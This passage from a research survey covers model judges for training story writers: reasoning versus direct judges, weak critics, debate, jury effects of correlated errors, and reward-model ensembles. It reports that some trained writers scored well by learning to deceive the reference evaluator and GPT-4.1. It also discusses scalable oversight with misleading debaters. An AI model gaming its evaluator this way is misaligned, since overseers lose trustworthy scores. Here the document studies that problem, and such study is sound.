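Raychev and colleagues ran a training experiment that varied the sizes of the writer and the judge. Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges of the same size on fixed pairs of stories. But the reference model rated the writers trained by direct judges higher in seven of eight settings. The table shows how far the direct judge's writer was ahead at its highest rating.

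| Writer | Judge | Direct judge's lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. In the first four rows, the judge stays the same size while the writer grows, and the reasoning judge falls further behind each time. If that pattern held in general, reasoning would be least useful when the writer is strongest relative to its judge. However, each row compares only one run of each kind, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

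Writers trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their highest rating by the end of training, losing 130 points on average, compared with 60 for writers trained by direct judges. A more accurate judge didn't always train a better writer. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference model on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better writer.

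The comparison doesn't show that the reasoning itself is to blame, because the two kinds of judge were trained differently. The direct judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning behind them. Raychev and colleagues suggest that a judge could learn reasoning that works on stories like its training examples but fails on the stories a writer later produces, though they did not test this.

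Their experiment includes one comparison without the confound, in which they used the 4-billion-parameter model as a judge in both modes before any training. The reasoning judge's writer reached 542, against 476 for the direct judge's. After training, the order reversed, with 803 for the reasoning judge's writer and 961 for the direct judge's. The reference model is itself a direct judge and learned by the same method as the small direct judges, so it may share their preferences. The outside judge, Qwen3-235B, found no clear difference between the two kinds of writer.

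*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result with general instructions. The reference evaluator, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, labelled the training data for judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Every direct judge led to overoptimization, and a larger one only delayed it. The reference evaluator's scores kept rising for writers trained by reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

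These reasoning judges first learned to copy the reference evaluator's reasoning, then trained with rewards for accurate scores. When the researchers left out the first stage, the reasoning judges failed just as the direct ones had. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had also learned from rewards alone, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Copying helped here but not in LitBench, perhaps because this judge copied the evaluator whose judgment was the standard, while the LitBench judge copied GPT-4.1 and then had to predict forum readers' votes. Ye and Benton's judges, which improved greatly after training on critiques, had likewise learned from the expert that graded the results.

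Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens before scoring. Their agreement with the reference evaluator was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89, and the judge that reasoned longest trained the highest-scoring writers. Agreement alone can't explain that result, because a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly reached 0.90 when given the reference evaluator's grading criteria, and training on its scores still led to overoptimization.

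However, the successful writers got their scores largely by learning to deceive the reference evaluator, and their outputs also deceived GPT-4.1 on a separate test that included creative writing.

### Critique as advice to the writer

A novelist can learn a lot from a reader who says "I got lost in the middle", even if that reader would be a poor judge of a literary prize. A weak model's critique may help in the same way, because it only has to point to something worth a second look. If the critique flags that the gull makes no sense in a manual, the writer can add a hint, ignore the complaint, or explain everything and spoil the story.

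*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having a strong model revise its answers after a weak model criticised them. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critique |
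|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

None of these tasks is creative. On the mathematics problems, the critic alone solved only 40.0% in one attempt, so it was clearly weaker than the model it advised. But there were only 60 problems, and the gain from 71.7% to 75.0% amounts to two of them. The gains over 16 attempts are also easy to overrate, because the science questions are multiple choice and a model that varied its answers more would get more of them right at least once. In creative writing, someone would still have to work out which of the 16 versions of a story is best.

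Much of the improvement may come from the chance to revise rather than from what the critique says. The model working alone never revised its answers, and the researchers did not test revision without a critique. They did test bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and giving them to the strong model for every attempt at that question. On IFEval, the model still succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 88.0% of the tasks, which preserves nearly four-fifths of the gain. On the science questions, bad critiques eliminated the gain, so the content of the critique mattered more there.

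The second part of the experiment trains the strong model so that it no longer needs the critic. In each round:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer in light of the critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model, without the critique, learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the critique.

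For a question $x$, an original answer $y$ and a critique $f$, the last step minimises

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{frozen}}$ is a fixed copy of it that also reads the critique, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The strong model is therefore its own teacher, and the critique affects only what the teacher predicts.

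On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there until the end of training. On 121 science questions, a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, but had fallen to 39.3% by the tenth.

The filter is the main obstacle to using this method on fiction. An automatic check of the revised answer determined whether the weak model's advice had worked. With stories, a judge would have to compare the revision with the original, and a weak judge might well choose the version in which the keeper explains his loneliness. The method would then be limited by the judge's ability, just as ordinary training on its verdicts is.

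Researchers are also studying feedback on stories, but not yet from a weaker model to a stronger one. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) examines whether feedback is specific to the story, identifies its biggest problem, and would improve it if followed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to give such feedback without examples of revised stories. In *LLM Review* (2026), several models each write a draft, comment on one another's drafts and revise their own. No model sees another's revision, which should keep the stories from becoming alike. The reviewers are the writer's peers. To test weaker reviewers, an experiment could replace them with much smaller models and have experienced readers compare each revision with its draft.

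### Critiques and debate from stronger models

A strong model can also help a weak judge. Jin and colleagues trace this idea to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which used model-written critiques to help people find flaws in summaries. A reader can check such a critique against the original text, even if they would have missed the flaw on their own.

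A deliberately misleading critic is a bigger problem. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater is expected to expose the other's false claims, which would give the one with the correct answer an advantage. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Judges did better with debate on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer.

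The study also compared debate with having the judge answer the question alone. Debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. Judging fiction is the second kind of task, because the judge can read both stories. A debater can point to a line or offer an interpretation, but has no hidden text to reveal.

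Later work also suggests that weak judges make poor use of debates. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with greater general ability did better in debates about factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding in its title. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a benefit when the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer, as a judge of fiction would, though it used code and logic problems.

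The format also seems to matter. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed conclusion than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. The danger for fiction is that two strong models with the same taste could agree on the ornate story and leave the judge nothing to object to.

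Weak judges can also be too easily impressed by reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) showed judges either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that produced it. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 64% of answers without the reasoning and 94% with it, while its accuracy fell from 55% to 41%. A persuasive critique of a story could have a similar effect.

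Debate relies on there being a correct answer. Experimenters need one to measure whether the judge improved, and the method relies on a false claim being harder to defend than a true one. But neither lighthouse story is false. One debater can praise the memories for their warmth and the other the manual for its restraint, and both can be sincere and accurate, so the judge may reward whichever debater argues better.

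*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports one of the few experiments with subjective questions. According to the paper, neither the debaters nor the judge has access to the truth on these questions, and nobody can compute the judge's accuracy. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive the debaters are when they argue for or against their prior beliefs.

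Debate could still settle some of critics' claims about a story. A debater who says that the last scene repeats an image from the first can quote both passages, and the judge can check them. The same goes for contradictions, ignored instructions and details such as the gull. A judge that had missed these would have better grounds for its verdict, although it would still have to decide how much they matter.

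### Isolating the effect of the critique

A good test would use one model and change only what it writes before its verdict. Experienced readers would first choose the better story in each of many pairs by strong writers. The model would then judge every pair in both orders under four conditions: immediately, after critiquing the pair, after writing an equally long passage of irrelevant text, and after critiquing a different pair. If irrelevant text helped as much as the critique, the benefit would come from extra computation. If critiquing a different pair helped as much, the benefit would come from something general, such as a reminder of what to look for, rather than from attention to the stories being judged.

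The researchers should count the verdicts a critique corrects separately from those it makes wrong, since the two can largely offset each other and leave accuracy almost unchanged. If the critique reverses 20% of verdicts and 60% of those reversals are corrections, accuracy rises by only four points, and detecting this reliably would take about 1,000 pairs. Recording the judge's probabilities for A and B before and after the critique would also help show whether it becomes more certain without becoming more accurate.

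Testing critiques in training requires at least four judges, all built from the same model and trained on the same readers' choices. Two would give a verdict directly, and two would write a critique first. In each pair, one judge would learn by imitation and the other from rewards for correct verdicts, which would separate the effect of writing a critique from the effect of the training method. The judge that learns to write critiques by imitation should copy ones written by the readers who made the choices, so that it doesn't learn a stronger model's taste. Each judge would then train several copies of the same writer, because single runs vary too much, and readers who had not helped to train the judges would compare the stories.

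## Whether several judges together do better than one

Suppose five judges each pick the better of two stories 65% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority picks the better story about 76% of the time. For an odd number of judges $k$, each right with probability $q$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k}\binom{k}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{k-j}$$

Nine such judges reach 83%, and the figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. This is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If it held for language models, developers could use many weak judges in place of a strong one. But when each judge is wrong more often than right, the majority does worse than a single judge. If five judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 41% of the time. So if every judge leans towards the keeper's memories over his manual, a vote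 will favour the memories even more reliably than any one judge would.

### What correlated errors do to a vote

Model judges learn from much of the same text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If one judge's error has variance $v$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance $v(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$, while the average of $n$ independent judges would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

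$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Seven judges whose errors correlate at $\rho = 0.6$ are worth about 1.5 independent judges, and adding more such judges can't raise that above $1/\rho$, or about 1.67.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 7 judges | 21 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
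| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The same number shows what a panel adds to best-of-$n$ selection. If each judge's score has correlation $r$ with quality, and the error parts of the scores correlate at $\rho$, the panel's average score has correlation

$$r_{\text{panel}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k_{\text{eff}}}}$$

If five judges' scores each correlate with story quality at $r = 0.3$ and their errors are independent, their combined score correlates with quality at 0.58. Using that score to choose from 16 stories gains 1.02 standard deviations of quality, compared with 0.53 for a single judge. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.6, the combined score correlates with quality at only 0.36, and the gain is 0.63.

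Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number of judges does not predict how often a majority is right, because that depends on why the judges' errors coincide. Some errors are noise and would differ if another judge read the same pair. Others come from a shared blind spot, as when every judge misses what the gull is doing in the manual.

Suppose five judges share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on 25% of pairs, and each is independently right 87% of the time on the rest. Each judge is then right on 65% of all pairs, and their errors correlate at about 0.6. A majority vote raises accuracy to 74% by removing nearly all the independent errors, but adding more judges with the same blind spot cannot raise it above 75%.

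*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a different correction for correlated votes, which lets the chance of a correct vote vary from pair to pair according to a beta distribution. With the same accuracy and correlation, this correction predicts that five judges would reach only 66% accuracy. So an experimenter who knows only a panel's average accuracy and error correlation can't tell whether voting will help a lot or hardly at all. The paper does conclude from its own experiment that the dependence between errors matters more than the size of the jury.

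### How alike model judges are

Researchers have measured this mostly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

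Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this with the measure

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that probability would be if they had the same accuracies but were otherwise independent. A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as their accuracies predict.

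Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. If a panel's judges are similar to the writer, they may therefore all overrate its work.

Differences between models also helped in weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger model gained more from the smaller one's labels when their mistakes were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy. The small supervisors had first trained on each task and started out 4 points more accurate on average than the larger models, so this is not evidence about supervisors that are worse at the task than the models they train.

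Other studies computed the effective number of judges directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used language inference, which mostly means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used labels for products in online shops, and Hossain and colleagues mainly used pairs of chatbot answers.

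| Study | Panel | Correlation between errors | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | not given | about 2 |

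When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost every time they agreed. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions.

Correlated votes can also make a leaderboard look more certain than it is. Ten judges that compare 100 pairs of texts produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In one part of the data that Hossain and colleagues used, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%.

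In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six models from different companies, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Averaging the six models' ratings matched human judgment slightly less well than using the best model alone. The average correlated with the ratings of three trained people at 0.50, while the individual models' correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

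If the six models' ratings had a similar spread, these figures imply that the ratings correlated with each other at about 0.8. Adding more models like these, however many, would then raise the correlation with people's ratings to only about 0.51. Yet the models gave quite different answers when asked which of 26 standards matter for judging creativity. Two models rated 20 of them as important, and another rated only 11.

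The researchers also tested descriptions of products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with and without a sentence about matters such as brand prestige or fashion. The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings but did not significantly change the ratings of any of the six models. Averaging the models could not have restored a consideration that none of them used, though for fiction, insensitivity to an author's prestige might be an advantage.

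### Panels in use

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of using several small judges instead of one large one. Its panel combined Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4. The table shows the panel's agreement with people on three sets of factual questions, as Cohen's κ, and its rank correlation with human votes on chatbots.

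| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Panel | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but on the factual questions it barely differed from its best member. GPT-4 could also have done much better, as telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's best member varied between columns, and nobody would have known in advance which model to pick, so a panel can protect against choosing a bad judge even if it doesn't beat a good one. Kohli's panel was less useful, since its best member beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two of three datasets and tied with it on the third.

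*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger panel on a subjective task. Twenty models wrote advice about 100 personal conflicts and then judged one another's answers. The council's ranking matched human preferences better than any single judge's did. It also separated 90.5% of pairs of models with 95% confidence, while the average judge separated 53.3%. However, the 90.5% comes from pooling every judge's votes, which probably makes the confidence intervals too narrow. When the researchers first reduced the votes on each comparison to a majority verdict, the council separated 73.7%, the same as its best single judge. A model's skill at giving advice was only weakly related to its skill at judging it, which fits the view that writing and judging are separate abilities.

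The evidence on fiction is less direct, although panels already judge it, as in Mazur's benchmark. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested three model judges on very short stories, and the judges agreed closely with one another but disagreed with the experts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested one judge on 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5. Human readers gave the two groups 3.27 and 3.16, which was not a significant difference.

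A judge that gives every AI story the same score adds nothing to a panel's ranking of those stories, because it leaves their order unchanged. This judge's scores did vary on the human stories, but its ratings for surprise were unrelated to the readers' ratings. A panel might recognise surprise better, but only if the other judges don't share this weakness, and an experiment with one judge can't show whether they do.

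*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared rankings from three judge setups with those of 678 marketing professionals, who had chosen between short advertising ideas. The judges' rankings matched the professionals' weakly and inconsistently, and each setup had its own biases. Judges with different biases are better candidates for a panel than judges that share a bias. But the professionals saw little difference between the models, choosing the best model's ideas over the worst model's only about 61% of the time, so even a good judge might have struggled to reproduce their ranking.

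### Repeated samples and minority vetoes

Asking one judge several times takes fewer resources than using several different judges. Raychev and colleagues tried this with judges that reason before answering, taking the majority answer from 5 or 16 samples for each pair of stories. They report only modest gains in accuracy on fixed pairs. In training, they used a single sample for each order of the stories because more samples would have required extra computation.

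Sampling a judge repeatedly and taking its most common verdict can make it less accurate. Suppose a judge picks the better story 90% of the time on 60% of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest. A single sample is right 66% of the time. With enough samples, the majority is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to about 60%. Unlike resampling, averaging scores from several rubrics, as Ye and Benton did, varies what the judge looks for, but the same model applies every rubric.

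Panels seem to work better when their judges differ in instructions as well as model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined two to five judges that rated texts for sentiment and toxicity. Panels whose members also differed in settings such as the prompt had less bias than panels whose members differed only in the model. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and going beyond three brought little further benefit.

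A panel can also let a minority of judges veto, instead of following the majority. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used 14 models to check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than a quarter of the invalid ones. The researchers therefore threw out any comment that at least four judges rejected.

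The veto caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. In the estimates of how often each model's feedback was valid, which were the goal, the largest error was 4.8 percentage points with majority voting and 2.8 with the veto. But the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the right number, and the panel still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid comments.

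A veto makes sense when judges often overlook faults but rarely invent them. In fiction, that may be true of contradictions and ignored instructions. It is less likely to be true of dullness, which four of the 14 judges could easily see in the keeper's manual. The opposite rule, sending a story to a human reader if a few judges rate it very highly, might work better for finding merits that most judges miss.

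### Ensembles as a training signal

In training, a panel is usually an ensemble of reward models whose scores combine into one reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with five judges instead of one. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score. Each judge had at most 1.3 billion parameters, the writer 1.4 billion, and the reference evaluator 7 billion. The task was to follow general instructions.

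The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$: the mean $\bar R$, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

The table applies these rules to invented scores for four stories, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Story | Five judges' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
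| A flashy story with a fault that one judge notices | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| A plain, competent story | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A story with a fault that no judge notices | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The keeper's manual, whose merit two judges notice | 9, 9, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The two cautious rules correctly rank the plain story above the flashy one, but no rule catches a fault that every judge misses. The penalty for disagreement also ranks the manual last. Cautious rules discourage whatever the judges disagree about, which may include the most original stories.

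With best-of-$n$, the cautious rules showed no overoptimization even with 12,500 samples. The plain average did overoptimize when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the judges' training pairs. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in quality but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single judge, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent the decline, and this noticeably lowered quality.

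Small judges can apparently supervise a larger writer for longer if they work together. However, the test favoured them because the mislabelled pairs were chosen at random, so the errors didn't teach all five judges to reward the same kind of bad answer. The shared taste of a forum's users could teach them to do so. The judge that Baldo and colleagues used was trained on forum votes and ended up rewarding "galactic" stories. Five copies trained on the same votes with different seeds would probably share that preference, so even the lowest of their scores for those stories would be high.

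*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that the judges in an ensemble can share most of their parameters. A single reward model with three separate output layers performed about as well as three complete models. Ensembles built this way need less compute, but the result also suggests that the protection against overoptimisation comes from small differences in how the judges turn a text into a score. Such differences are unlikely to help with a merit that the shared part of the model doesn't represent.

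### Which differences could raise the ceiling

A panel can do better than its best member only if the other judges are right on some of the pairs that member gets wrong, and if the voting rule lets their judgment prevail. The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different companies share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about 0.4 whether or not the models came from the same company.

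Mixing strong and weak models made a much larger difference. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

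Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the strongest members of five- and seven-judge panels with weaker but less similar models. This increased one measure of the panel's effective size by 25 to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A developer who picks the most accurate judges one at a time may therefore end up with several that make the same mistakes. But the gains in accuracy are small, and the researchers needed to know the correct answers to find the right replacements.

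For fiction, differences in training data are probably more promising. The judges trained on forum votes and on professional edits failed on different test sets, so each might correct some of the other's errors. But their scores also reflect different tastes. Averaging them produces a compromise between forum readers and editors, so a manual that editors love and forum readers ignore could get a middling score.

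Human readers can notice things that no model on the panel does, and their errors seem less alike than the models' errors. On the language-inference questions, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But people also share blind spots. The non-experts who rated published poems consistently preferred the beginners' work, and adding more readers like them would only have made that result more certain. Including some readers with experience of good fiction matters more than having many readers.

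Expert readers are scarce, so a common approach is to send them the pairs on which the model judges disagree. They should also read a random sample of the unanimous pairs, because judges that share a blind spot can agree on the wrong answer. The share of these pairs that the panel got wrong directly estimates the error that voting among the same judges cannot remove. The pairs it got wrong can also help in choosing new judges, since a candidate that gets many of them right is valuable even if its overall accuracy is mediocre.

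To test whether such a panel can judge stronger writers than its best member can, researchers would compare the two on stories by increasingly strong writers. They would need to choose the best member using a separate set of story pairs, and let it vote as many times as the panel has judges so that both use similar computation. If the panel's lead disappears as the writers improve, the panel was mostly removing noise, but if the lead holds for the strongest writers, the panel detects something its best member misses. When the two disagree on 20% of pairs, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy takes about 600 pairs at each level of writing.

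The equivalent test for training would use two ensembles of judges, equal in size and similar in accuracy. In one, all the judges would learn from the same forum votes but with different seeds. In the other, each judge would learn from a different group of readers. Researchers would train copies of the same writer with each ensemble. At several stages, experienced readers who had supplied no training labels would compare the copies' stories. The ensemble with different seeds might delay the decline in quality, but only the ensemble with different groups of readers could stop the writer from learning a fault that one group likes.
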